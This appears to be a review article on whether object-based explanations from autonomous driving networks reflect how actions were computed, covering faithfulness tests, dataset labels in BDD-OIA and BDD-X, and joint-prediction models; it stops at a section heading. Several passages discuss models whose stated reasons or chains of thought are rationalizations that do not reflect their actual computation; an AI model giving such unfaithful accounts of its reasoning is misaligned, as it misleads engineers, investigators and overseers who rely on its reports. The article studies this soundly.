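# Do object-based explanations of autonomous driving actions reflect how the action was computed?

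## What would make a driving explanation faithful?

Some automated driving systems output an action together with a short statement that names something on the road, such as a red light, a pedestrian or a closed lane. This statement is called an object-based explanation, and the action may be a class such as "stop" or a planned path. These systems are neural networks that learn from recorded driving, and they contain no list of rules in which a person could look up why the car braked. Developers offer the explanation as a substitute, but it can serve as one only if the named object played a part in how the network computed the action. A passenger reading the screen cannot check whether it did.

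A car stops at a junction where the light is red, a pedestrian is crossing and the car ahead is braking. Its screen shows "stopping because the light is red". The explanation is right about the light, fits what the car did and would convince most people, but the network may have stopped because of the car ahead. Red signals and brake lights often appear together in recorded driving, so a network can learn to stop when the vehicle in front slows down, and learn separately to output "red light" whenever a red light is in view. That network would stop and give the expected explanation at a busy junction, but it might drive through a red light at an empty one.

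### Faithful and plausible

The terms "plausible" and "faithful" come from research on language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. They illustrate the difference with a system in which a separate component learns to write explanations from examples written by people. This training makes the component good at sounding like a person, but doesn't guarantee that its explanations describe how the system made its decision.

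A rationalization is an explanation that a system produces to fit an action, without access to what caused it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, use the word for text that is consistent throughout with the scene and the path, when a computation that bypasses the text produces the path. A rationalization can be true. In the car that follows brake lights, "Because the light is red" would be a rationalization even though the light is red.

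Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful. An explanation approximates the computation and so loses information, so it is always possible to find an input where the two differ. They propose that researchers measure how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which inputs. That is a sensible standard for driving, where a model's explanations might be reliable at signalled junctions but not on motorway slip roads.

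### Four questions about one reason

When someone calls a driving explanation good or correct, they may have any of these questions in mind:

- Is the reason true of the scene? Anyone with the camera image can check whether the light is red. What the car did does not come into it.
- Does it match the reason that a human annotator gave? Datasets such as BDD-OIA, a collection of street scenes with human-labelled actions and reasons, make this easy to score. The annotator, however, was looking at the street and not at the network. If the annotator marked only the pedestrian, "red light" counts as an error even in a network that did stop for the light.
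- Does it fit the action? A red light fits stopping and does not fit speeding up. A researcher can measure this agreement by comparing the two outputs, without touching the model.
- Did the named object figure in the computation that produced the action? This is the question about faithfulness.

The answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose the network mistakes a red shop sign for a traffic signal and stops in the middle of a clear road. The explanation "Because the light is red" would be false, and no annotator would write it, but it would faithfully describe what went wrong. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg oppose using human ratings or human-written reference answers to test faithfulness. An explanation scores well by either measure if it is what a sensible driver would have said, but an explanation method also has to work when the model makes a mistake.

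### How the reason can connect to the action

The evidence needed to call an explanation faithful depends on how the model's designers connected the explanation to the action. In the simplest design, called joint prediction, the network turns the camera image into a set of internal features, and separate output layers use those features to produce the action and the explanation. The explanation has no effect on the action, so an engineer could delete the explanation layer from the finished network and the car would drive exactly as before. The explanation can still be accurate, provided that the features that produce "red light" are also the ones that produce the stop. To establish that, a researcher would have to change the light and see both outputs change, and would also have to find scenes in which the car stops for another reason and the explanation gives that reason instead.

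Models that write whole sentences can have this layout too. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) excluded the OmniDrive model from their experiments because its planner does not take the written reasoning as an input, so editing the text could not have changed the path.

A concept bottleneck is a stricter design, in which the network first computes a score for each of a set of named concepts, such as "red light" or "pedestrian crossing", and then computes the action from those scores alone. With *x* for the image, *c* for the scores and *a* for the action, *c* = *f*(*x*) and *a* = *g*(*c*), so the image can affect the action only through the scores. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that such a design is faithful by construction. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a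 claim that needs the same testing as any other, and recall that researchers considered attention weights inherently interpretable before later work cast doubt on them.

At the junction, a concept bottleneck could mislead in at least two ways. The score labeled "red light" might respond to brake lights. Or every score might be correct, but *g* might use only the score for the car ahead while the screen displays the red light. The designer would have to show that each score responds to the object it names and that the displayed concept affects the action.

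The newest arrangement puts text first. A vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and text and puts out text and a driving action, can write down its reasoning before it plans a path. The order suggests that the path follows from the text. Foutter and colleagues write the arrangement as

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(a \mid z, o)\,\pi(z \mid o)$$

where *o* is what the model observes, *z* the text, *a* the path and π the probability that the model assigns. The trouble lies in the factor π(*a* | *z*, *o*), which contains *o* as well as *z*. The model still has the images when it plans the path, and it may have learned to plan from them and disregard its own sentence.

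What Foutter and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness requires the path to follow the text, even when the images favour a different path. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the text, the path must turn right. This condition may be too demanding. "Stop for the red light" does not contain the distance to the stop line, so a model might take the decision from its text and the distance from its cameras. That model would fail the condition, but few people would call its reason a rationalization. A fairer requirement is that the decision in the text controls the manoeuvre and that the named object controls the decision.

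Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which is reasoning that improves the model's performance. A model may well drive better when it writes a sentence first, but that improvement doesn't show that the sentence describes how the model chose its path.

### Why researchers have to intervene

Watching the two kinds of car at the junction can't tell them apart as long as the causes keep appearing together. Foutter and colleagues formalize this argument. In their version, a mechanistically faithful model always produces text that a perfect judge would find consistent with the scene, with itself and with the path. But a model can also produce perfectly consistent text while computing the path in a way other than the one it describes. Checking for consistency can therefore show that an explanation is unfaithful, but not that it is faithful.

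An intervention changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. In driving, the two obvious things to change are the model's text and its input images. Manalu and colleagues edit the model's own text while keeping the images the same, to test whether the text affects the planned path. They also erase from the images an object that the text has named and have the model write and plan again, to test whether the object affects either output. The erasure idea is older than driving models, and Jacovi and Goldberg describe it for text. Deleting the words that an explanation marks as most relevant should change the decision, while deleting the least relevant words should not.

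Erasure can mislead in scenes like the junction. If a tester removes the red light from the image, the pedestrian on the crossing and the braking car in front remain. A network that gives full weight to all three would still stop, and a careless tester would conclude that the light had played no part. Jacovi and Goldberg report, without endorsing it, that such tests assume each part of the input contributes independently of the others. Traffic scenes often violate this assumption. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing scenes with a single cause, or by removing the causes in different combinations.

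When the action is a class, the result of an intervention is easy to read: the model still outputs "stop" or it does not. When the action is a trajectory, a series of future positions of the car, researchers measure how far it has moved. The usual measures are average and final displacement error, ADE and FDE. For two trajectories with positions $w_1,\dots,w_H$ and $w'_1,\dots,w'_H$,

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\lVert w_t - w'_t\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert w_H - w'_H\rVert.$$

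If two four-point paths lie 0, 1, 2 and 5 metres apart at successive points, the ADE is 2 metres and the FDE is 5. Normally one path is a human driver's, so these distances measure planning error. Manalu and colleagues instead compare a model's path before and after an intervention. A large value means that the path changed, but not necessarily that it got worse. A small value needs to be compared with a baseline, because rewording a sentence without changing its meaning can also shift the path a little.

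### What the tests can establish

Both kinds of intervention have precedents in research on chain of thought, the text that a language model writes step by step before it answers. Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), added a bias to the question, such as a remark suggesting answer (A). If the answer changed and the text did not mention the bias, they counted the text as unfaithful. Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), edited the text instead of the question. They cut the text short, inserted a mistake, reworded its beginning or replaced it with dots, and checked whether the answer changed.

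Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness. The tester changes a model's input and compares its outputs, which shows only whether the outputs are consistent with one another. They argue that this self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the answer and the explanation could come from pathways that share no parameters. For example, one part of a driving network could stop the car for red lights while an unconnected part writes about red lights. If the light were erased, the car would drive on and the sentence would disappear, even though the part that wrote the sentence had no role in stopping the car.

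They also compared the existing tests on 11 language models and five tasks, with 100 samples per task. For LLaMA 2-7b on one task, the share of explanations that passed as faithful ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, scored at or near 0% on some tests and 100% on others, because the edits hardly affected it. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

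The objection applies fully to erasing an object and watching both outputs, but less to editing the text and watching the path. In a model that writes before it plans, the text is an intermediate stage, and a path that follows the edit shows that this stage has an effect. Parcalabescu and Frank group the tests of Lanham and colleagues with the rest. They are right that such a test leaves the model's inner workings unexamined, but it can show that the model used the words, even though it doesn't show how.

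*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that chain of thought can mislead and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that much of the evidence confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. They repeated the hint test on three small models, and the test marked at least 80% of the texts as unfaithful in every setting. Yet replacing those texts with dots changed the answer in more than a fifth of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so the text had affected some of the answers. Giving a model more tries sometimes made it more likely to mention the hint at least once. When the hint was presented as a Stanford professor's opinion, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 tries nearly 90% of the time. When the hint was in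 the question's metadata, more tries made almost no difference for the small models. The automatic judge that decided whether a text mentioned the hint had a precision of only 36%, but the results of the other tests held when they kept only texts with none of the hint's words.

For driving, the most useful part of the reply is its method for splitting a hint's effect in two. Zaman and Srivastava first add the hint to the question but keep the old text, which measures the hint's direct effect on the answer. Then they keep the old question but insert the text the model wrote with the hint, which measures the effect that passes through the text. With the professor's hint, this second effect was above zero for all three small models on every task, even though the text did not mention the hint. An equivalent test for driving would add a pedestrian to the image but keep the old sentence, then use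 the old image with the sentence the model wrote for the image with the pedestrian.

The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations also applies to the junction example. If the light and the pedestrian both contributed to the stop, a sentence that names only the light is incomplete. The same sentence is unfaithful if the light contributed nothing, even if it adds other true statements. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and their results do not justify calling an explanation faithful when it cites a light that had no effect on the stop.

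### Who relies on the explanation

An engineer who reads the explanation "red light" after a bad stop will start with the part of the system that recognises signals. If the network was reacting to brake lights, the engineer will repair the wrong part. A crash investigator also needs to know what the network responded to, and a convincing but wrong explanation may be worse than none. Jacovi and Goldberg make this point with the example of a judge who reads a model's explanation of why a defendant is likely to reoffend and takes it for the model's actual reasoning. Passengers can mostly judge only whether an explanation is plausible, and there is some evidence about what they find plausible.

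In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people short overhead animations of 14 traffic scenarios. The participants explained why a blue car acted as it did to reach its goal, what in the scene had influenced it, and what would have had to be different for it to act otherwise. Another 382 people rated the 986 explanations. Explanations about goals and those about influences, such as "because the light is red", scored about equally well, and both scored slightly higher than those about what would have had to be different. Whichever kind of explanation the participants had been asked to write, raters gave higher marks for quality and trust when they saw the car's goals or intentions in it, and this predicted the marks better than any other feature in the study. It made no difference whether the writers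 thought a person or a computer was driving.

These ratings measure plausibility. The participants were explaining on-screen movements that no driving model had produced, so there was no computation for their explanations to match. Gyevnar and colleagues note that a satisfying explanation may not help people predict what the car will do. A developer could raise such ratings by adding a purpose to every sentence, without changing the network. Gyevnar and colleagues see a particular risk after a crash, when an account of what the car "wanted" could draw attention away from the people who designed it.

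## What do the annotated reasons in driving datasets record?

Driving networks learn to give reasons from examples. People made most of these examples by watching recordings of ordinary driving and noting what they thought was the reason for a manoeuvre. Researchers also score the networks against these notes, so the scores can't reflect anything the notes leave out.

### How BDD-OIA was labelled

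Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, built BDD-OIA from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos. Most driving footage contains few scenes in which the driver has something to decide, so they selected 22,924 five-second clips with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. The average BDD-OIA image shows 8.0 pedestrians and 11.8 vehicles, compared with 1.2 and 9.7 in BDD100K. The dataset's project page of the same title (2020) gives a looser rule of more than five pedestrians or more than five vehicles.

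Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled the clips with four actions and 21 reasons. The actions are moving forward, stopping or slowing down, and turning or changing lane to the left or to the right. The reasons are fixed phrases such as "road is clear" or "obstacle: person". Several actions and several reasons can apply to one clip, so its label consists of two rows of zeros and ones:

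$$A \in \{0,1\}^4, \qquad E \in \{0,1\}^{21}.$$

The workers labelled the actions open to the driver, regardless of which one the driver took. Xu and colleagues used data from the car's motion sensors to work out the actual manoeuvre for 11,236 training images. The driver went left in 111 of them, or 1%, while the workers marked a move to the left as possible in about a quarter of all clips. Many BDD-OIA reasons therefore concern an action that the car could have taken but didn't.

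Six of the twelve left and right reasons explain why the car could not make a move: an obstacle, a missing lane or a solid line on either side. The other six, such as "on the left-turn lane", support a turn, although Xu and colleagues write that the left and right reasons explain why a move is impossible. *A Study on Explainable End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Feng, 2025) groups the first six under "can't change to left lane" and "can't change to right lane". A car waiting at a red light beside a solid line could be labelled with both "traffic light" and "solid line on the left", but only the first is related to the stop.

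The label does not record which reason belongs to which action. In *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) had to list the 33 action-reason pairs they considered logical before they could score actions and reasons together.

Xu and colleagues call the objects behind the reasons "action-inducing", meaning that a change in the object's state should change the driving action. A pedestrian who steps off the pavement is one example. Checking whether the pedestrian meets this causal definition would require comparing the same street with and without the pedestrian. The workers saw only the filmed street and judged from experience what would matter to a driver.

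### The published counts

Xu and colleagues report 5,255 clips in which a rider is the obstacle and only 233 in which a car is, although they had selected the clips for heavy traffic. Hosseini Azad and colleagues list the same 21 numbers in the same order, with a different name beside every one of them. Some of the differences are:

| Clips | Name in Xu and colleagues | Name in Hosseini Azad and colleagues |
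|---|---|---|
| 7,805 | Traffic light is green | Follow traffic |
| 5,381 | Traffic light | Obstacle: car |
| 1,539 | Traffic sign | Obstacle: person |
| 233 | Obstacle: car | Obstacle: rider |
| 5,255 | Obstacle: rider | Traffic light |
| 666 | Obstacles on the left lane | On the left-turn lane |
| 4,503 | No lane on the right | Obstacles on the left lane |

The names in the right-hand column are very probably correct. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (Ling, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives counts of the reasons in a reduced version of the dataset with about half of the images. That version has 2,397 images with obstacles on the left. Under the published names the full dataset has only 666, but it can't have fewer than a subset of it. The same contradiction appears for "no lane on the left" (1,477 against 150) and "solid line on the left"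 (2,464 against 316). None of the counts for the reduced version exceeds the corresponding number in Hosseini Azad and colleagues' list.

The published counts seem sound. In Voxel51's *BDDOIA Safe/Unsafe Action Dataset for FiftyOne*, a community-made copy, the total for each label position is within 14 of the published figure. But the copy keeps the published label names, as does *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), which also lists 233 cars and 5,255 riders.

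With the names corrected, a rider is a reason in about 1% of the clips, so a network has few examples to learn that label from. Networks are usually scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the network's labels that are right with the share of the human labels it finds. Feng's network scored 0 on riders and 0.599 on cars, and the network of Hosseini Azad and colleagues scored 0.114 on riders. A system trained on BDD-OIA will therefore rarely give a cyclist as its reason, even if a cyclist made it stop.

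### Errors and gaps in the labels

Ling and colleagues removed duplicates and images with missing or empty annotations, and kept 11,300 of the 22,924 images. The removed images were not necessarily mislabeled, since a duplicate can carry a correct label. Hosseini Azad and colleagues used 22,835 images, almost the full set. The two teams' scores therefore come from quite different collections, though both teams call theirs BDD-OIA.

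Some labels are wrong about the scene. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) shows an image labelled "traffic light is green" in which no traffic light is visible. The same image has no reason for stopping or for not turning left. One possible cause is that the workers labelled five-second clips, but Xu and colleagues, and later Hu and colleagues, used only the last frame of each clip. For example, the car could have passed under a green light two seconds before the last frame, which would make the label correct for the clip but not for the image.

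A network can match such a label only by using cues other than the light, perhaps the movement of surrounding traffic. Its score then rises for naming an object that isn't visible in its input.

Hosseini Azad and colleagues show two images in which they consider the human labels wrong and their network right. In one, the label allows a right turn where there is snow, a pavement and a person. They present these cases as evidence of their network's accuracy, so the cases are weak evidence of how common such errors are. The rate at which two workers agreed on a label would have been a better guide, but the paper by Xu and colleagues does not report it.

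Other labels are too vague to test. Hu and colleagues object to "follow traffic" on a congested street, and to "traffic light" with no further detail. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems*, list the traffic light label as "traffic light is red", which is presumably what the workers meant when they gave it as a reason to stop. The label "car" is harder to clarify. BDD-OIA has no boxes that tie a reason to an object, so "obstacle: car" could refer to any of a dozen cars. A researcher who wanted to erase the car and see whether the network still stops would first have to guess which one the worker meant.

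Hu and colleagues tried to fill these gaps with GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. They gave it the last frame of each clip and asked in turn which objects the image shows, which of them matter most for driving, and what their details are. Its descriptions are more detailed than the 21 phrases, and a separate object detector locates the objects in the image. But GPT-4V, like a human worker, has no access to the network that will later learn from its descriptions.

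### Free-text reasons in BDD-X

The older BDD-X dataset contains sentences instead of fixed phrases. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) collected these sentences for 6,984 videos totaling over 77 hours. An average video lasts 40 seconds and contains three or four actions. The annotators also came from Mechanical Turk, and Kim and colleagues selected people who knew US driving rules.

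Each annotator imagined being a driving instructor and described what the driver was doing and why. They entered the action and the reason in separate boxes, with a start and end time for each action. For example, one annotator wrote that the car was changing to the left lane and gave a stopping school bus as the reason. This is more informative than a BDD-OIA label because it describes one action at one time and singles out one vehicle.

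Annotators could pause the video and move back and forth through it. This helped them find the moments when the driver's behaviour changed, but it also let them explain an action by something that happened later. For example, an annotator who had already seen a pedestrian step out could write that the driver slowed down for the pedestrian, when the driver may have slowed for a junction and noticed the pedestrian afterwards.

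Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these sentences are often rationalizations, because an observer, rather than the driver, wrote them. They add that the real reference answer would be a human explanation of what the vehicle's controller was "thinking", which nobody can currently obtain.

Two gaps separate the annotated reasons from the network's computation. First, the annotator infers a human driver's reasons from the outside and may get them wrong. Second, even a driver's perfect report of those reasons would describe a person's decision, while the explanation is meant to describe a network that later learned to imitate the driving. Kim and colleagues used the annotated sentences to train an explanation generator whose attention they aligned with that of a driving network, and they judged its output partly by how well it matched the human rationalizations.

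### Smaller and newer datasets

Feng and co-workers created the nu-AR set by applying the BDD-OIA labels to about 1,500 frames from nuScenes, a large collection of driving recordings. They wanted to test whether a network trained on BDD-OIA also works on other streets. The set is too small for the rarer reasons. Hosseini Azad and colleagues counted ten riders and two traffic signs in it, and found no examples of two of the 21 reasons. They score both missing reasons as 0 and include them in the average over all reasons, so no network could reach an average of 1 on this set.

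Honda's driving datasets label stops with causes such as a red light, congestion or a crossing pedestrian. This avoids one problem with BDD-OIA, because each cause is assigned to a stop that actually happened. However, annotators still chose the causes by watching the recordings.

The reasons in DriveLM, which Hu and colleagues describe as a popular question-answering dataset for several driving tasks, are answers to questions about the scene. An answer can be correct even if it did not influence any manoeuvre.

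NVIDIA's Chain of Causation data, made for its Alpamayo driving models, have stricter rules. The reasons must not be vague, and they must not refer to anything that happened after the decision. The second rule addresses a problem with BDD-X, which let annotators watch ahead. Both rules make it more likely that a reason could have caused the recorded manoeuvre, but they can't establish that it did. They also have no bearing on what happens inside a model trained on the data.

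Motional, a developer of self-driving cars, has released nuReasoning, a dataset with over 105 hours of difficult situations such as road works at night and animals crossing. It has 247,000 reasoning annotations with human quality checks, and some of them describe what would happen if something were different. These counterfactual annotations come closer to the definition of an action-inducing object than a list of reasons does. But an annotation that the car could have driven on without the pedestrian is a judgement about traffic, and a network that learns to repeat it may still brake when the crossing is empty.

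### What a high score shows

All of these datasets record the reasons an onlooker, human or machine, would give to justify a manoeuvre. A network that scores well has learned to give the same reasons. This is useful because the network must recognise lights, lanes and people to do it, but researchers cannot learn from its score how it arrived at its action.

Xu and colleagues trained one version of their network on the reasons alone, and it reached an explanation F1 of 0.418. The best version trained on both reasons and actions reached 0.422. The scores are practically the same, even though the first version had not learned to choose an action and so had no decision for its reasons to reflect.

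A low score is equally hard to interpret, because a network also loses points when it gives a faithful reason that the annotator did not select. Cleaner labels would reduce such cases and make the score a better measure of agreement with careful observers, but not a measure of faithfulness.

### What a test of faithfulness would need

A dataset can provide scenes for testing which objects a given network responds to, but it cannot record which explanations are faithful, because that differs from one network to the next.

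Each reason in such a dataset would need a box around the object it names and a link to the action it explains. Each scene would also need a second version that differs only in that object, for example with the light changed to green or the pedestrian removed. If a scene has two possible causes, such as a red light and a braking car ahead, it would need four versions, showing both causes, each cause alone, and neither. A network that responds only to brake lights would not stop in the version with a red light and no car ahead.

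The tester would also want versions in which something irrelevant has changed, such as a parked car on the far side of the road. If the network's action or reason changes in those versions too, the editing itself may be affecting the network. The existing annotations could help choose which objects to change and which to leave alone. Real streets don't come in matched versions, so most of the scenes would have to come from a simulator or edited images.

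## Does predicting the reason together with the action link the two?

The first network trained on BDD-OIA outputs its actions and reasons side by side. Xu and colleagues, who built the network and the dataset, argue that learning to predict the reasons as well helps a network choose better actions, and their results support this. But a network can benefit from learning the reasons and still choose an action without using the reason it displays.

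### How the 2020 network works

The network takes one image, the last frame of a clip, and processes it in five steps:

1. Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, turns the image into a grid of features with 2,048 numbers at each position. It proposes regions that may contain an object and extracts a 7 × 7 patch of features for each one.
2. A global branch compresses the features of the whole image to 256 numbers per position, also on a 7 × 7 grid. These features carry the context, such as the layout of the road.
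3. The network joins the global features to the features of each object, which gives 2,304 numbers per position.
4. A selector gives each object a score, and the scores of all objects add up to 1. The network keeps the *k* objects with the highest scores, normally ten, and discards the others.
5. Three fully connected layers turn the features of the kept objects into scores for the four actions and the 21 reasons.

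BDD-OIA does not mark which objects matter, so the selector can only learn to keep objects that help the network predict the labels. Xu and colleagues call these kept objects action-inducing, but the network attaches a copy of the global features to each one. It could therefore keep the traffic light and still base its action on something elsewhere in the image.

During training, the network adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

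$$L = L_A + \lambda L_E, \qquad L_A = \sum_{j=1}^{4}\ell(\hat A_j, A_j), \qquad L_E = \sum_{j=1}^{21}\ell(\hat E_j, E_j).$$

Here $\hat A_j$ and $\hat E_j$ are the network's outputs, $A_j$ and $E_j$ are the human labels, and $\ell$ is the binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network assigns less probability to the right answer. If a label applies, the penalty is about 0.1 when the network gives it a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. λ sets the weight of the reasons in the loss. No term compares the action with the reason, so the loss adds no extra penalty when the network outputs "turn left" together with "obstacles on the left lane".

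### What training on reasons did for the actions

Xu and colleagues trained the network with several values of λ. The table gives F1 scores on the test images, and the overall scores are averages over all predictions.

| λ | Forward | Stop | Left | Right | Actions overall | Reasons overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (actions only) | 0.783 | 0.758 | 0.419 | 0.568 | 0.675 | – |
| 0.01 | 0.819 | 0.760 | 0.504 | 0.605 | 0.696 | 0.329 |
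| 0.1 | 0.784 | 0.769 | 0.562 | 0.627 | 0.709 | 0.371 |
| 1 | 0.829 | 0.781 | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.734 | 0.422 |
| ∞ (reasons only) | – | – | – | – | – | 0.418 |

The action score rises with each increase in λ. Xu and colleagues froze the object detector, so training on the reasons could only change the global branch, the selector and the final layers. The network also computes the action through this global branch and selector, so the higher scores are good evidence that the reason labels improved the features used to predict the action.

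Xu and colleagues go further and say that the reasons expose the network to the causal relation between a red light and slowing down, which it would otherwise have to infer. The gain of 0.211 for left turns could be an example, because labels such as "solid line on the left" identify the part of the scene that rules out the move, which an action label doesn't. They also note that the gains are largest for left and right, the rarer actions, where a network has few examples and is most likely to learn accidental patterns.

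The gain was much smaller in a later network. When Hosseini Azad and colleagues also varied λ, their average F1 over the four actions rose from 0.698 without reasons to at most 0.709 with them. Their overall action score was 0.713 without reasons and between 0.710 and 0.715 with them. They had given left and right turns double weight in training, which may already have provided much of the benefit that reasons gave the earlier network. The benefit of training on reasons seems to depend on the rest of the design.

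Xu and colleagues also trained versions of the network with parts removed or changed:

| Features used | Actions overall | Reasons overall |
|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 0.605 | 0.351 |
| Whole scene only | 0.704 | 0.419 |
| Whole scene and 10 random objects | 0.709 | 0.413 |
| Whole scene and 5 selected objects | 0.720 | 0.416 |
| Whole scene and 10 selected objects | 0.734 | 0.422 |

Selecting the right objects makes the predicted actions a little more accurate, but makes almost no difference to the accuracy of the predicted reasons. A network with no separate object features predicts reasons such as "obstacle: person" about as well as the full network. Xu and colleagues conclude that the reasons depend mostly on context. The network isn't necessarily guessing, because the features of the whole scene could still include information about a person. But the boxes the full network draws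 around its selected objects are poor evidence of where its reasons come from.

These comparisons show how well a network performs when it is trained without a certain part. A network trained without object features may learn to rely on other cues, so its performance doesn't show what the full network uses in a given scene. Xu and colleagues did not change an object in an image and check whether the action and the reason changed too.

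### A reason that is always true and never the cause

Suppose a car should stop exactly when the traffic light is red. A test set has 1,000 scenes, half with a red light and half with a green one. In 950 of them, the brake lights of the car ahead are on when the traffic light is red and off when it is green. The network has learned features for both the traffic light and the brake lights, but its action output uses only the brake lights and its reason output uses only the traffic light.

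| Traffic light | Brake lights ahead | Scenes | Action | Reason given | Action correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | On | 475 | Stop | Light is red | Yes |
| Red | Off | 25 | Drive on | Light is red | No |
| Green | On | 25 | Stop | Light is green | No |
| Green | Off | 475 | Drive on | Light is green | Yes |

The traffic light never affects what the car does, yet the action is correct in 95% of the scenes and the reason in 100%. The reason also matches what a careful annotator would write in every scene, and it fits the action in 950 of them.

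A second network could use the traffic light for both outputs and still give the same actions and reasons as the first in those 950 scenes. A tester can tell them apart by taking a scene with a red light and lit brake lights, then changing the traffic light to green while leaving the brake lights on. The second network then drives on, while the first still stops, although its reason changes to "light is green".

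A tester could also identify the first network by separately scoring the 50 scenes in which the lights disagree, because its action is wrong in all of them. The average over all 1,000 scenes would not show this. Such scenes are harder to find in BDD-OIA because the labels don't record which objects appear together. The networks also make so many other mistakes on that dataset that 50 more would not be noticeable.

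In 25 scenes of the example, the car drives through a red light that the network has detected and displayed as its reason. So running a junction doesn't prove that the car failed to detect the pedestrians or the traffic light, contrary to what Xu and colleagues suggest.

The best argument for joint prediction is that learning the reason makes the right feature available to the action output. The network already has a feature that identifies the traffic light without error, and using it for the action would remove the remaining 5% of mistakes, so training could lead the action output to use it. However, the traffic light is the better cue only in the 50 scenes where the lights disagree. If the training data contain few such scenes, or if some are mislabeled, the network has little to learn the difference from.

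The action output may also use both cues without giving the traffic light enough weight to matter. Let *r* be 1 when the traffic light is red and *b* be 1 when the brake lights are on, with 0 otherwise, and suppose the car stops when

$$0.3\,r + 0.7\,b > 0.5.$$

With brake lights on, the sum is 1.0 at a red light and 0.7 at a green one, and the car stops at both. With brake lights off, the sum is 0.3 at a red light, and the car drives on. The traffic light changes the sum but never the decision, so a tester who looked only at the action would conclude that the network ignores the light, while one who looked at the sum would find some influence. The decision matters most for judging an explanation such as "stopping because the light is red".

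### The networks that followed

Later networks for BDD-OIA have better feature extractors, and some connect the reason to the action differently. One of these networks is *NLE-DM* (Feng, Hua and Sun, 2023). The table lists overall F1 scores. The NLE-DM scores come from a comparison by Hosseini Azad and colleagues. Ling and colleagues used their own reduced version of the dataset, so their scores are not comparable with the others.

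| Network | Actions | Reasons | What the explanation is based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2020 | 0.734 | 0.422 | Features shared with the action |
| Dong and colleagues, 2021 | 0.729 | 0.525 | Features shared with the action |
| Feng and colleagues, 2023 | 0.733 | 0.517 | Features shared with the action |
| Ling and colleagues, 2024 | 0.727 | 0.603 | Features shared with the action |
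| Hu and colleagues, 2025 | 0.762 | No score | Objects and sentences that add most to the action score |
| Hosseini Azad and colleagues, 2026 | 0.710 | 0.551 | Shared features and the action output |

Between 2020 and 2026, the reason score on the full dataset rose from 0.422 to 0.551, while the action score of the same networks fell slightly. The two scores also diverged on nu-AR, the small set of street images from nuScenes. Hosseini Azad and colleagues compared three networks on it, and the one by Xu and colleagues had the best action score (0.777) but the worst reason score (0.396). The network by Hosseini Azad and colleagues scored 0.739 for actions and 0.584 for reasons.

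Developers can therefore raise the reason score a good deal without improving the driving decisions that the reasons are meant to explain. The two outputs could still be connected inside any one network, since errors in the action labels may limit how far the action score can rise.

#### Better features, same layout

Dong and colleagues dropped object selection. Their network divides the image features into positions and combines them with a transformer layer, so a lane marking on one side of the image can affect how the network processes the other side. Separate output layers then predict the actions and the reasons. For comparison, they trained networks that used only the detected objects, which scored between 0.047 and 0.330 on reasons. A network that used the whole image without a transformer scored 0.352. Dong and colleagues point out that an object detector tends to ignore the road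 surface and lane markings, which many of the 21 reasons concern.

The average scores over the 21 reasons should not be compared between Dong and colleagues' paper and Xu and colleagues' paper. Dong and colleagues report an average of 0.482 for one of the object-only networks, although its overall score is 0.047. In Xu and colleagues' results, the average is lower than the overall score. Dong and colleagues may have given credit for correctly leaving a reason out, in which case a network that named almost no reasons would still score just under 0.5.

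Dong and colleagues present the reasons as a sanity check that the network has learned the right causal relations, but they did not test whether an action depended on the reason given for it. In the brake-light example, 950 of 1,000 scenes would pass this sanity check.

NLE-DM first uses semantic segmentation to assign each pixel a class, such as road or car. A second module uses the resulting features to predict actions and reasons together. In his thesis, Feng reports that training on the reasons made the decisions more accurate, as Xu and colleagues had found. But he writes that such explanations "often fall short of revealing the internal processes of the network". His next network therefore added an overhead map of the surroundings. This map can show whether the network detected a car, but not whether it stopped because of the car.

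#### Confidence in the reason

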